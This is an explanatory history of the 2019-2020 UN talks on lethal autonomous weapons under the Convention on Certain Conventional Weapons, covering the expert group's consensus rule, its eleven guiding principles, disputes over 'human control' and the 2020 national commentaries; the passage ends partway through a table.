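# The UN talks on autonomous weapons under Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski, 2019 to 2020

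## The convention, the expert group and its chair

Diplomats use the term lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) for weapons that could find and attack a target without a person deciding on that particular attack. States have discussed such weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) since 2014, and since 2017 they have done so in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) open to every party to the treaty. Ljupčo Jivan Gjorgjinski, a diplomat from North Macedonia, chaired the Group in 2019 and again from late August 2020. The talks in those two years produced eleven guiding principles, national commentaries on them (invited by a different chair, Jānis Kārkliņš of Latvia) and a mandate to work on a "normative and operational framework" that nobody had defined.

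### The treaty and its consensus rule

The CCW dates from 1981. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *The United Nations Disarmament Yearbook* (2020) describes it as an umbrella convention that supplies the legal framework, while separate protocols, each with its own membership, contain the bans and restrictions. A state that joins should accept the convention and at least two of the protocols. Protocol III deals with incendiary weapons and Protocol IV with blinding lasers. Amended Protocol II, on mines and booby traps, had 106 parties at the end of 2019, and Protocol V, on unexploded munitions left after a war, had 96. Because of this design, states could add a sixth protocol on autonomous weapons without changing the other five.

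The parties (High Contracting Parties, in treaty language) meet once a year for a few days, and 87 of them came in November 2019. They make decisions at this annual meeting, while an expert group can only make recommendations. A larger Review Conference normally takes place every five years. The fifth was in December 2016 and the sixth in December 2021.

A single state party can block a decision at any of these levels. The United Nations' *Final report* (2017) on that year's annual meeting states that the Group must conduct its work and adopt its report by consensus. The meeting's chair, the British ambassador Matthew Rowland, had consulted on a revised agenda but found no consensus for it, so the parties went back to the earlier version.

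Ray Acheson follows the talks for Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom, which wants a ban. In *This cannot be kicked down the road any further*, Acheson (2019) complained that consensus has come to mean unanimity, with every government holding a veto over every document. That description is hard to dispute, but it leaves out that the military powers presumably tolerate the forum partly because nobody there can outvote them.

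### The weapons and the law

Brehm (2019), writing for the advocacy group Article 36, described the concern as weapons that select and attack targets by processing sensor data, without human intervention. Selecting and engaging a target are the "critical functions", and delegations generally wanted the debate to centre on them. A sentry gun that selects and fires at targets on its own has autonomy in both functions, while a missile that steers itself to a point chosen by a soldier has autonomy only in navigation.

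The Group had no agreed definition of LAWS in 2019 or 2020. At a late-night sitting in August 2019, Russia exasperated other delegations by repeatedly denying that autonomy was a key characteristic of these weapons, according to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin's chapter *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems* in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Russia argued that many weapons already in service have some autonomy and that this need not be a problem.

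International humanitarian law (IHL) governs how the parties to an armed conflict may fight, whoever started it. An attacker must tell military targets from civilians (distinction), must not cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage expected (proportionality), and must take feasible steps to spare civilians (precautions). According to *Law does not discriminate nor can we* (2019), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the negotiators of the 1949 Geneva Conventions balanced military necessity against humanitarian considerations. The Group later used the same two terms to describe the balance the CCW is meant to strike.

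Article 36 of Additional Protocol I of 1977 adds a duty that applies even before a war begins. A state that develops or acquires a new weapon must check whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Diplomats call this check an Article 36 review. Each state conducts its own review and need not publish the result.

In 2019 every delegation accepted that international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons. Australia, Israel, Russia, the United States and others held that the existing law is enough, while many states wanted new binding rules.

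### From informal meetings to an expert group

The talks began as informal meetings held each year from 2014 to 2016. In December 2016 the Fifth Review Conference set up the Group and told it to "explore and agree on possible recommendations" on options for dealing with the technology, taking into account all proposals, "past, present and future". Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin call this wording purposefully broad. After three years of talks, states still held very different views of what the problem was, and so of how to solve it.

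The Review Conference planned ten days of meetings for 2017 under Ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill of India. The Group first met on 13 November of that year, but for only five days. It met for the full ten days in 2018, again under Gill. The United Nations' *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists the four outcomes that were by then the standard options: a binding treaty, a political declaration, better application of existing law, or no further legal measures. The Group could not choose among them. It did agree on ten "possible guiding principles", but qualified even these as "without prejudice to the result of future discussions".

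Gjorgjinski's first session, in March 2019, was the seventh CCW meeting on autonomous weapons, by the count in Ethics and Technology's *Resume CCW GGE LAWS 2019 I* (2019), and the fourth of the formal Group.

### A chair without a vote

Gjorgjinski was minister counsellor and chargé d'affaires ad interim of North Macedonia in Geneva, which meant he ran the country's diplomatic mission while no ambassador was in place. The annual meeting of November 2018 named him chair and gave the Group seven days of meetings in 2019, three fewer than the year before. Acheson blames Russia alone for the cut.

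Because the group never votes, its chair has no casting vote and cannot overrule anyone. The chair can, however, propose the agenda and timetable (which the states must still adopt), call informal meetings, write the drafts that everyone else comments on, and issue a non-binding summary on personal authority. Gjorgjinski did all of this in 2019.

Gjorgjinski's provisional programme of work, dated 19 March, six days before the session, listed several questions under each topic. One was whether autonomy belongs to a weapon as a whole or to its separate tasks. According to Digital Watch's *UN GGE on LAWS* (2019), delegations also had to describe how far people control the weapons their countries already have. The examples listed were air defence systems, missiles, active protection systems, loitering weapons, mines and sentry weapons.

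Even this met resistance on the first morning, when there was a proposal to strike out the questions, on the ground that they would take time from substance, and to shorten the discussion of the human element as well. Other delegations objected. Someone suggested a footnote saying that the questions were the chair's own and not subject to consensus, but one delegation rejected the footnote and wanted the questions moved to a separate "food for thought" paper. Gjorgjinski replied that he had always intended them as food for thought. The questions stayed in use, and several delegations answered them. Those who addressed the question about tasks thought that one function of a system, such as navigation, could be autonomous while another, such as target selection, was not.

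The questions relied heavily on IHL, and Gjorgjinski explained why in the United Nations' *Chair's summary of the discussion of the 2019 Group of Governmental Experts* (2019). He wrote that autonomy comes in degrees and that all but the simplest weapons consist of subsystems that may themselves be sophisticated, so a lethal autonomous weapon is hard to define precisely. Under IHL, one can first ask what distinction, proportionality and precautions require of the people who carry out an attack, and define the weapon later. He called IHL a "toolbox" for breaking down the complexities and thought it made "a precise normative discussion" possible.

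It was also the only vocabulary that every delegation had already accepted, which must have mattered in a body that worked by consensus. But the choice had a drawback. Austria, Brazil and Mexico complained that the debate on human involvement left out ethical considerations, and delegations disagreed over whether human rights law and international criminal law had any place in the Group's work. According to Acheson, Russia objected in August to references to any international law other than IHL.

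Gjorgjinski inherited four agenda items and added a fifth, on the challenges that the new technology might pose to IHL. He took the idea from the opening paragraph of the 2018 principles. Every state had already accepted in that paragraph that there were "potential challenges", which probably made the item hard to refuse.

Much of the debate under it concerned Article 36 reviews. The European Union and the Netherlands wanted states to be more open about their reviews and to share good practice. Austria answered that the reviews are national procedures, run at each state's discretion, and so do nothing to build an international standard. The International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, a group of scientists, doubted that reviewers could properly examine functions that depend on machine learning. Speaking for Human Rights Watch in *Statement on International Humanitarian Law,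 CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2019), Bonnie Docherty argued that the weapons would challenge IHL directly and that the CCW had to deal with them to live up to its stated goal. Russia and the United States, by contrast, thought greater precision could help armies obey the law.

Gjorgjinski also dropped the general debate, the round of prepared national statements that usually opens a UN meeting. Nearly fifty speakers had taken part in the one in April 2018. Delegations had asked him early in the year for a discussion aimed at outcomes, and the March meeting had only five days. By his own account, the result was "interactive, technical and focused". The speakers' lists in Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* suggest that delegations mostly gave their national positions on the Wednesday instead, when nearly fifty speakers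 took the floor on policy options. They spent Thursday and Friday in informal exchanges on written summaries of the earlier discussions.

### Drafts, informal days and a long night

After March the Group had two official days left, 20 and 21 August, to agree on a report. Gjorgjinski added informal consultations in May, in June and twice in August. Some of these were short. The timetable in the United Nations' *GGE on LAWS* (2019) allots three hours to the one on 13 August. Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin put the consultations at three days in total, which brought the year's meetings to ten days, as many as Gill had had.

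The consultations covered successive versions of the chair's text. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2019 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists draft conclusions and recommendations of 19 May, 19 June, 9 August, 19 August and 21 August. For the May meeting, the chair placed each proposed conclusion under one of the existing guiding principles. For the June meeting, he presented some points as possible new principles, and the Group added an eleventh principle that summer.

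Some delegations, France above all, pointed out drawbacks of the informal days. The sessions fell outside the official agenda and had no interpretation, so delegations did not have an equal chance to attend or to speak in the language they preferred. Russia's complete absence was a more serious weakness under the consensus rule, because three months of drafting did not commit any delegation that had stayed away. Acheson reported that the Russian delegation arrived on 20 August with a long list of changes, some of which would have undone language agreed in earlier years.

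The last sitting ran until 03:08 on 22 August. *While a few countries control the CCW, we risk losing control* (Acheson, 2019) gives a campaigner's account of how the chair handled the text that week. When Russia asked for changes in every paragraph, the draft was shown on a screen with the edits tracked. Ireland and South Africa asked why a passage on biased algorithms had disappeared, although no one had opposed it, and got no real answer. Gjorgjinski kept a passage on weapon reviews, arguing that it had wide support and had been discussed at length. Acheson objects that other language with at least as much support did not get the same protection. The chair needed every state's assent, so he had reason to attend most to the state most likely to withhold it, which could explain the events Acheson describes without any personal bias on his part.

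Gjorgjinski could also issue a summary without anyone's consent, and he did so on 8 November, five days before the annual meeting. In it he restored the lost wording on algorithms that may "amplify social biases, including gender and racial bias", as a record of questions that delegations had raised. He also used the summary to press the annual meeting for a mandate to develop a "framework", a word the Group had failed to agree on in August.

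### Timeline, March 2019 to April 2021

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25–29 March 2019 | The Group holds its first session under Gjorgjinski |
| May and June 2019 | He convenes informal consultations on his first drafts |
| 13 and 19 August 2019 | Further informal consultations |
| 20–22 August 2019 | The Group adopts its report and recommends eleven guiding principles |
| 8 November 2019 | Date of Gjorgjinski's summary of the year |
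| 13–15 November 2019 | The annual meeting endorses the principles, sets a mandate for 2020 and 2021, and names Kārkliņš chair for 2020 |
| January to August 2020 | Kārkliņš chairs and invites national commentaries; the pandemic upsets the sessions planned for June and August |
| Late August 2020 | Gjorgjinski takes over from Kārkliņš |
| September 2020 | The Group meets under Gjorgjinski |
| April 2021 | Gjorgjinski issues his summary of the 2020 discussions |

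## The eleven guiding principles

In August 2019 the Group dropped the word "possible" from the ten principles of 2018 and inserted a new paragraph, (c), on human-machine interaction. The old (c) to (j) became (d) to (k), with the same wording as in the 2018 United Nations report. The Group also kept the proviso about future discussions, so delegations could still argue for or against new rules. Apart from (c), states that accepted the 2019 list conceded almost nothing beyond what they had conceded a year earlier.

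### Law and responsibility

Principles (a), (b) and (d) concern the law and accountability. Under (a), IHL applies in full to every weapons system, including any LAWS that states may develop or use. Under (b), people must remain responsible for decisions to use a weapon, because nobody can transfer accountability to a machine, and states should consider this throughout the weapon's life cycle. Under (d), states must ensure accountability for developing, deploying and using new weapons, in part by operating them within a "responsible chain of human command and control".

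Principle (a) adds no new duty for a government that already accepts IHL. In *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), a policy note from the advocacy group Article 36, Richard Moyes pointed out that no state in these talks had ever argued that IHL did not apply. He was more troubled that none of the eleven principles mentions human rights law, which governs the use of weapons outside armed conflict, for example by police.

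Principles (b) and (d) leave open how far a commander can answer for an attack they did not foresee. Article 36 argues that a commander may be accountable for a weapon because of their place in the chain of command, yet not reasonably responsible for what it did if the institution had authorised it to operate with too much scope. It warns that armed forces might get used to this, until no one in particular is accountable or responsible. Brazil similarly feared that the weapons would dilute accountability, in the sense of "legal answerability over one's actions and choices". According to *Convergence?* (Kayser and Beck, 2019), a survey of European positions for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, Belgium held that the commander always remains responsible and that there should never be an accountability gap. Both countries could accept (b) because it does not settle how much a commander must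 know about an attack in advance.

### Principle (c) and the loss of "human control"

Under the new principle, (c), human-machine interaction, in whatever form and at whatever stage of a weapon's life cycle, should ensure that the potential use of the weapon complies with international law. In deciding on the "quality and extent" of that interaction, states should consider a range of factors, including the operational context and the characteristics and capabilities of the weapon as a whole. A state therefore has to think about human involvement for each weapon and each setting. But (c) sets no minimum for that involvement and does not specify whether it must come before launch, during flight or both.

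This vagueness made agreement possible. When there were still only ten principles, the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS, asked for another on human-machine interaction. Most states wanted the term "human control", which had been the most common since the talks began, though they did not all mean the same thing by it. Estonia saw control as a practical means of ensuring that the use of force complies with the law, not as a separate legal rule. Austria wanted a binding international norm on the minimum level of control, and thought people must be able to override the system.

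The United States and Australia objected that "control" could be read in different and even contradictory ways. The United States preferred "human judgement". Its Department of Defense already required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin note. The choice of word matters in practice because a commander can exercise judgement before launch and then be unable to stop the weapon, whereas several delegations thought control required the ability to intervene. Others replied that every weapon has a point after which nobody can intervene. Gjorgjinski recorded both views in his summary, an addendum to the United Nations' *Report of the 2019 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2019).

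Australia offered what it called a "system of control", the procedures by which people direct its military capabilities through design, development, training and use. Under this approach, no single step has to provide all the control. Article 36 thought that the Australian paper, like an earlier British one, reduced the problem to bureaucratic mechanisms without answering the central questions.

Belgium, Ireland, Luxembourg and the United Kingdom tried to find a compromise with terms such as human responsibility, supervision, involvement and authority. The Group settled on "human-machine interaction" as the umbrella term. It came out of the 2018 talks, in which the Group had considered "touch points" between people and machines, from political direction before development to assessment after use. The body of the 2019 report contains the phrase "elements of control and judgement", which combines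 the majority's word, "control", with the American one, "judgement".

The chair's draft still included "human control" when the August session opened, and the Group was to spend part of the next two years reaching common understandings of the term. According to Acheson, Russia tried on 20 August to remove every reference to human control, ethics and morality. Acheson describes the United States, France, Russia and the United Kingdom as the most vocal opponents of the term, and says they were particularly keen to keep it out of principle (c). Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin attribute its removal from the final report to American insistence. France's opposition was odd because its armed forces minister had said that year that France would not leave life-and-death decisions to a machine that escaped "any form of human control".

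Austria, Brazil, Chile, Costa Rica, Ecuador and South Africa tried to restore the phrase but failed. Brazil and Costa Rica were prominent critics of the deletion, and they had a point, since the Group's earlier reports had used the term. Brazil took its complaint to the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee in October. In a statement included in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *High-level concerns on killer robots at UN* (2019), it said it was disappointed that the report contained no clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. Brazil hoped that later talks would establish "meaningful human control in the interface between humans and machines", combining its preferred term with the one the Group had adopted.

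The deletion was narrow. "Human control" was not in the ten principles of 2018, though that year's report used the phrase elsewhere, for instance in describing proposals for a treaty and for a political declaration. "Human command and control" remained in principle (d). In the early hours of 22 August, the US delegation said it was open to discussing human control in future, and Austria, Germany, Brazil and Chile replied that they now expected it to be a key subject the following year.

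In the same late-night debate, Russia denied that autonomy is a key characteristic of LAWS, which Acheson found "rather surreal". The denial was consistent with Russia's earlier statements. In a 2018 working paper, Russia had wanted the Group to discuss future weapons with advanced artificial intelligence and leave out existing systems with a high degree of automation. In October 2019 it told the General Assembly's committee that no working models of LAWS existed, so nobody could agree on their basic characteristics. If autonomy were the defining feature, the Group would presumably discuss weapons already in service, including Russia's. The dispute also weakens (c), which covers weapons "based on emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons systems". Without an agreed way to recognise such a weapon, each state decides for itself which of its weapons (c) covers.

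### Reviews, safeguards and possible benefits

Principle (e) restates the duty to review new weapons. It opens with "in accordance with States' obligations under international law". The advocacy group Article 36 reads this phrase as tying the duty to its treaty source, without implying that the whole duty is customary law, which would also bind states outside the treaty. A government that has not joined Additional Protocol I could therefore accept (e) and still deny that it owes a full review under Article 36 of the Protocol. Principle (e) also leaves open how to test a weapon that learns and whether anyone outside the government should see the result.

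Under (f), a state that develops or acquires such weapons should consider their physical security, protection against hacking and false data, the risk that terrorist groups will get them, and the risk of proliferation. Because the state need only consider these issues, it can still proceed as planned. Principle (g) is firmer. States should assess the risks of new technologies in any weapon, and take steps to reduce them, at every stage from design to deployment.

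Moyes liked principle (g) best. Because the Group worded it loosely and did not tie it to a treaty, he thought it might cover sources of unpredictability inside a system, and also harm that builds up over many attacks, which IHL does not capture when it treats each attack separately. But (g) sets no threshold at which a risk becomes unacceptable.

Under principle (h), which came mainly from the United States, states should consider how the new technologies could help in "upholding compliance" with IHL, for example through greater accuracy in selecting and hitting targets. Article 36 granted that a new weapon may put civilians at less risk than an older one, but objected to the word "compliance". It argued that commanders can always comply with the law, if necessary by calling off the attack, and that the states promoting (h) do not admit to having commanders who break it. This is a fair criticism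 of the wording, but it does not refute the American argument about accuracy. Some delegations thought that weighing benefits against risks at all was a slippery slope. Several also warned that a government whose own soldiers are safer may resort to force more readily. Principle (h) does not require anyone to show that a benefit is real or to specify which older weapon it is measured against.

### Limits on the discussion itself

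The last three principles apply to diplomats and policymakers more than to armies. Under (i), those drafting policy should not anthropomorphise the technology. For example, someone who objects that a robot "cannot apply the rule of proportionality" implies that applying the rule is the robot's job, when the obligation falls on people. Moyes noted that some campaigners against the weapons make this mistake, and called (i) a useful reminder.

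Under (j), neither the discussions nor any later measures should hamper progress in or access to "intelligent autonomous technologies" for peaceful purposes. The Group did not explain how these differ from the technologies elsewhere in the list. Article 36 found it implausible that states would outlaw sensors and computers by accident, and pointed out that the CCW's ban on blinding lasers had not visibly harmed civilian technology. Article 36 had more sympathy for the worry about access, since governments might class a technology as dual-use and then decide on political grounds who may buy it.

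Principle (k) describes the CCW as "an appropriate framework" for the subject, given the balance the Convention is meant to strike. The word "an" leaves room for other forums. The principle is consistent with two statements from October 2019, when Finland called the Group "the only game in town" and Liechtenstein suggested bringing the Group's discussions to the General Assembly.

### An illustration: a munition that hunts radars

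In this invented case, two states buy the same munition but use it differently. The munition circles over an area, detects radar signals, compares them with a stored list and dives on any emitter that matches, without human approval.

| Setting | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Search area | 10 km by 10 km of desert | 100 km by 100 km, including some villages |
| Duration | 20 minutes | 6 hours |
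| Target type | One model of air-defence radar | Any radar on a long list of military signals |
| Human role after launch | An operator can call it off | None |

Both states accept under (a) that IHL applies. The munition detects signals but not the people near the antenna, so the commander has to protect civilians by choosing the place, time and target list. State A surveyed its area of desert that morning. State B relies on intelligence that the enemy keeps its radars away from houses, but by the fifth hour a mobile radar may have parked beside a clinic. State B will answer that the law requires feasible precautions and that its planners took them before launch.

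Under principle (b), each state can name the officer who ordered the launch, but State B's officer accepts responsibility for every strike without having known about any particular one. Belgium argued in March 2019 that a longer operation and a wider area make it uncertain "exactly when, where and why" an attack will happen, and thought such weapons undesirable for that reason. Some in the Group thought that human judgement must come reasonably close in time to the attack to remain valid, but the Group did not include this in (b).

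The two states differ most under (c). State A cites its operator. State B cites its tests, its training, the target list its specialists compiled and the commander's decision to launch. The principle allows for "various forms" of interaction at "various stages", so State B has an arguable case. State A's arrangement is not foolproof either. An August working paper (United Nations, 2019) listed what a supervisor needs, including enough time and a means to intervene, and warned of automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine too readily. State A's small search area does not make its munition any less likely than State B's to misread a given signal. The scientists of iPRAW, the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, called such restrictions "boxed autonomy" and told the Group that they can reduce the harm a system does inside the box without making the system itself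 more predictable.

Under principle (e), both states review and approve the munition. State B's lawyers might find it lawful in sparsely populated areas and leave commanders to judge whether a region with a few villages counts as sparsely populated. Someone chooses the area and duration settings on the day of use, so the review limits them only if the reviewers made those limits a condition of approval.

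State B could even argue that the radar-hunting munition is not a LAWS, so principle (c) does not apply to it. India had suggested that a key characteristic of LAWS was the ability to learn or to redefine a mission independently, and this munition can do neither. Costa Rica and Peru thought that test too restrictive. Belgium, Ireland and Luxembourg used a broader one, seeing a problem in any weapon that could go through a targeting cycle without human intervention, with the final intention of applying lethal force. The munition would probably meet that description if it was meant to kill the radar's crew.

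The people involved knew that the numbers were missing. In its statement to the November meeting, *States must address concerns raised by autonomous weapons* (2019), the ICRC asked whether states should limit the tasks, duration and area of operation of such weapons, and whether someone should supervise them and be able to switch them off. Two years after the Group began work on (c), the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2021) found that states still disagreed about the limits that existing IHL sets.

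### Endorsement in November 2019

The annual meeting of 13 to 15 November endorsed the principles, and the United Nations printed them as the third annex to the meeting's final report. According to Acheson's *The CCW is still standing, but to what end?* (2019), delegates negotiated that report behind closed doors, in small rooms without interpreters or civil society. The parties adopted it by consensus but could not agree to start formal work on a legal instrument, LeGrone reported in *Decision on Autonomous Weapons Talks Eludes CCW* for the Arms Control Association.

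Endorsement gave the principles political weight but no legal force of their own, because states do not sign or ratify an annex to a meeting report. Only (b), (d) and (e) use the word "must", while most of the others use "should". Any legal duties, such as those in (a) and (e), come from the law that the principles restate.

Governments and campaigners also disagreed about whom the principles were meant to guide. The EEAS had said the original ten should guide how states act, and encouraged governments to take them into account in national practice. France described the eleven as guidance for developing and using the weapons. Moyes pointed to the introductory sentence, which refers to "the continued work of the Group", and to (i) and (j), which mention future policy measures. He concluded that the principles were guidance for further negotiation and not a policy in themselves. His reading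 fits the opening and the last three principles, but (f) and (g) are plainly for governments that build or buy weapons.

France and Germany also promoted the principles outside the CCW. On 26 September, seven weeks before the CCW parties endorsed the list, foreign ministers backed a declaration on LAWS by the Alliance for Multilateralism, a French and German initiative to promote a rules-based international order. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of groups that want a ban, at first counted at least 16 ministers besides the French and German ones. Wareham and Kantack (2020), in *Report on Activities*, later wrote of dozens of countries, including Canada, Chile and Mexico. The declaration included the eleven principles as an attachment and called for them to be applied worldwide, elaborated and expanded. It also called for weapons "firmly grounded in International Law and state-control",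 a phrase that leaves out "human control".

Both governments had been calling for a political declaration, a document whose commitments are politically but not legally binding. Article 36 complained that they could now say they had delivered one, although its content was the same list the Group had drafted. Article 36 was right about the content, but the ministers also asked for more work on the principles, and Germany told the General Assembly's committee in October that it wanted the Group to move on towards "strong normative and operational frameworks".

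Brehm (2019), in *Struggling for meaning at the CCW*, doubted that the principles would slow the push towards more autonomy, because they do not "commit to certain behaviours" or state core values. Moyes, writing for the same organisation, did find a general commitment in principle (g). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots called additional guiding principles "a form of diplomatic treading water".

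Supporters pointed to what the Group had agreed on. SIPRI counted the adoption of the eleven principles as progress, and Finland called them an excellent basis for a practical outcome. China, which wanted a treaty against fully autonomous weapons, praised Gjorgjinski's part in reaching consensus. The ICRC also thanked him and welcomed principle (c) in particular, but insisted that existing IHL rules "do not provide all the answers" and that states still had to decide where to set limits.

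Article 36 has the stronger argument about immediate effect, since the list did not require any state to change a weapon or a procedure. The claim of progress rests mostly on principle (c), in which every CCW state accepted that the way people and machines work together should ensure lawful use. States that wanted limits could now argue about how much human involvement that requires. Japan proposed to begin by identifying the factors that should determine the quality and extent of human-machine interaction.

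## The 2020 commentaries and the disrupted sessions

The Group was due to meet on 22–26 June and 10–14 August 2020, according to Reaching Critical Will's *2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*. The pandemic prevented both sessions. The Group instead met for five days in September, with Gjorgjinski again chairing and Russia absent. Much of what it discussed came from papers that governments had written over the summer.

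### Kārkliņš asks for commentaries

Jānis Kārkliņš, the Latvian ambassador who chaired the Group for most of the year, had decided on written papers before anyone knew that the sessions would be disrupted. He explained the plan at an online forum that Germany held on 1 and 2 April. *Urgency of dealing with autonomous weapons is highlighted in Germany's online forum* (Geyer and Acheson, 2020) reported that more than 300 people from 70 countries registered. Kārkliņš had asked states for national "commentaries" on how they put the eleven guiding principles into practice. He planned to identify what their approaches had in common, use that to start a discussion of an international framework, and begin drafting a final document for 2021. Since states could not agree on what an autonomous weapon is, he suggested setting aside the technical debate and starting from the idea that people should always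 remain in control of lethal force.

Pamela Moraga of Chile objected to the plan. She argued that the principles were the "minimum common denominators" of several years of talks, meant to guide the Group, and that a state that applied them at home would be treating them as binding norms. She also expected the exercise to favour countries that were developing such weapons over those that wanted to prohibit them, presumably because the developers have more national practice to describe. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2020) made a similar complaint in its commentary, writing that the principles were never "an end in themselves".

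Moraga's second fear did not come true, at least judging by the number of papers. Costa Rica, which has no army, sent a commentary, as did Ecuador, Guatemala and Mauritius. In September, Human Rights Watch (2020) agreed that the principles were not an end in themselves but told the Group that the exercise had led to "more substantive discussions".

At the German forum, every speaker in the session on the principles called principle (c), on human-machine interaction, the cornerstone of the Group's work, and the papers would also concentrate on it. Kathleen Lawand of the ICRC called for the kinds of limits the ICRC had asked about in November 2019. Karl Chang, a lawyer at the US Department of Defense, opposed any new standard on human control.

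### The dispute over remote meetings

Most states, including France and the United States, wanted to continue online or in a hybrid format and asked for flexibility, according to Laura Bruun of SIPRI. Pakistan, Russia, South Africa and Venezuela objected that some delegations had worse technology than others and that delegations would have to work across time zones. Russia wanted no meetings until everyone could attend in person. France had complained of unequal access to the informal days of 2019, but in 2020 it supported a format that other states opposed on similar grounds.

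Supporters also pointed to wider access. In its *Statement to the CCW GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2020), the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots welcomed a conference open to people who could not be in Geneva. Small delegations could presumably save on travel too, though that would be little help to officials who had poor connections or had to join in the middle of the night.

The compromise was to hold two hybrid sessions, on 21–25 September and 2–6 November. Distancing rules limited each delegation to one person in the room, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Maintaining momentum during the pandemic* (2020). Everyone else took part by video, and the UN broadcast a CCW meeting live for the first time.

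Fifty-six states took part, against an average of 90 at the eight earlier meetings. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Diplomatic talks re-convene* attributes the low turnout to registration opening only days before the meeting. Fewer than half of the convention's 125 parties were present, and one of the 56 states, Egypt, had signed the convention without joining it. Pakistan, South Africa and Venezuela attended despite their objections.

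Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2020 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a draft programme for the November session dated 27 October, less than a week before the opening. The organisers then postponed the session until health rules in Geneva allowed delegates to attend in person, so the Group had five days of formal meetings in 2020 instead of ten.

### How many papers

Published counts of the commentaries differ. Bruun gives 23 papers from 26 states, the Non-Aligned Movement (NAM, a large group of mostly developing countries) and civil society organisations. Human Rights Watch (2021) cites 30 submissions from states and the ICRC but lists 31 contributors: 28 states writing alone, the NAM, a group of nine states, and the ICRC. Elizabeth Minor of the advocacy group Article 36 also counted 30, from states alone. Minor (2020), in *'Autonomous' weapons*, used papers circulated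 by email as well as those on the UN's website, which may explain why Bruun's figure is lower.

Thirty is the better count of state papers, since readers can check it against the names. Six members of the nine-state group sent no paper of their own, so 34 governments put their names to at least one text, not counting those the NAM spoke for. Some papers missed the 1 August deadline. Israel and Italy dated their commentaries 31 August, and the United States dated its commentary 1 September.

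### What a person must do, and when

The U.S. government's *U.S. Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) places most of the human work before launch. It says engineers should test the weapon to make sure it performs as anticipated, and the authorities should certify that operators are properly trained. The controls should show what the system is doing and let a trained operator switch functions on and off. Lawyers should advise throughout development and review the weapon again if the armed forces modify it or plan a significantly different use.

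A commander may activate a weapon without knowing which specific targets it will select. The paper describes two lawful ways of doing so. The commander can use the weapon in an area that is itself a military objective, or against a class of targets, such as incoming projectiles, if the system identifies them reliably enough. The commander must also weigh the expected harm to civilians, taking into account who will be in the area while the weapon is operating.

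The paper requires less of people after launch. Armed forces must take feasible precautions, but monitoring the weapon is only one example, along with warnings and self-destruct mechanisms. In Geneva, the American delegation said more directly that the law does not establish a requirement for "human control" as such (U.S. government, *Agenda item 5(a)*, 2020).

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Chile, Germany, Ireland, Luxembourg, Mexico and New Zealand wanted more human involvement during the attack. Ireland explained in September that their joint commentary proposed testing whether people can supervise the weapon, prevent it from redefining its mission without human approval, and interrupt or deactivate its autonomous functions. They also wanted limits on area and duration, so that the legal assessment made during planning would still hold when the weapon fired. Minor adds that the nine saw value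 in combining prohibitions with positive duties.

The two texts would differ over State B's radar-hunting munition in the earlier example, which nobody can call off after launch. Under the American paper, State B could defend its use of the munition with good test results, a serious estimate of the civilians present and proof that it took every feasible precaution. Under the joint commentary, State B's inability to stop the munition would count against it even if the tests had gone well.

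Brazil signed the joint commentary and sent two papers of its own, which FUNAG, its foreign ministry's publishing foundation, reprinted in *Rio Seminar on Autonomous Weapons Systems*. One proposed working definitions of LAWS and of human control, and also dealt with accountability. At the German forum, Ambassador Alessandro Candeas had said that the degree of control should differ between defensive and offensive uses. This distinction is reasonable because the crew of a ship under missile attack may have only seconds to react, while an army planning a raid usually has time to think.

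Brazil's other paper, a "roadmap", assigns duties that start well before any attack. Engineers would work to benchmarks based on IHL, governments would share their rules for designing and buying weapons, and armed forces would use the weapons under rules of engagement and within a chain of command. A network of legal experts, with the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) as its hub, would look for gaps in the law. Brazil thought it "meaningless" to wait for the technology to mature before negotiating.

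Russia saw the human operator as a source of error. Just Security's *An enduring impasse on autonomous weapons* translates a passage in which Russia says its existing, highly autonomous systems help it respect distinction and proportionality, partly because they remove mistakes caused by an operator's mental or physical state, or by "ethical, religious or moral attitudes". It is odd to list these attitudes as a risk, because they may also lead a soldier to refuse an unlawful order. In the passage, humans contribute mostly through the design of the system.

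China also sent a commentary in September, which focused more on what governments should do before the weapons spread. China called for preventive regulation, modelled on the CCW protocol that banned blinding lasers in advance. This approach leaves the duties of the individual commander for later negotiation.

Across all the papers, Minor found at least 14 that raised limits on time and area, and at least 14 that mentioned technical features such as a communications link, recall or self-destruction. She thought states should agree on the principles of control before agreeing on technical features. A self-destruct mechanism, for example, can enforce a time limit, but somebody must first decide how long the weapon may operate. Her argument is persuasive, although she was looking for material to support the rules Article 36 wanted, and she cautioned that the states she cited may not share her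 conclusions.

### Six common points

Kārkliņš wrote a paper summarizing what the commentaries had in common. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, dates it to 1 September, while Reaching Critical Will dates it to 15 September. A letter of 27 August had already announced Gjorgjinski as his successor, so Kārkliņš was no longer chair on either date. In its *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020), the U.S. government thanked Gjorgjinski for "stepping in" and credited Kārkliņš with both the invitation and the paper.

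Bruun lists the six points, and each of them covers a disagreement.

| Common point | Where states differed |
|---|---|
| IHL applies to LAWS and regulates their use | Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States thought it sufficient; Brazil and Venezuela did not |
| The guiding principles apply throughout a weapon's life cycle | Finland and France thought them ready for national use; the NAM wanted further work on them |
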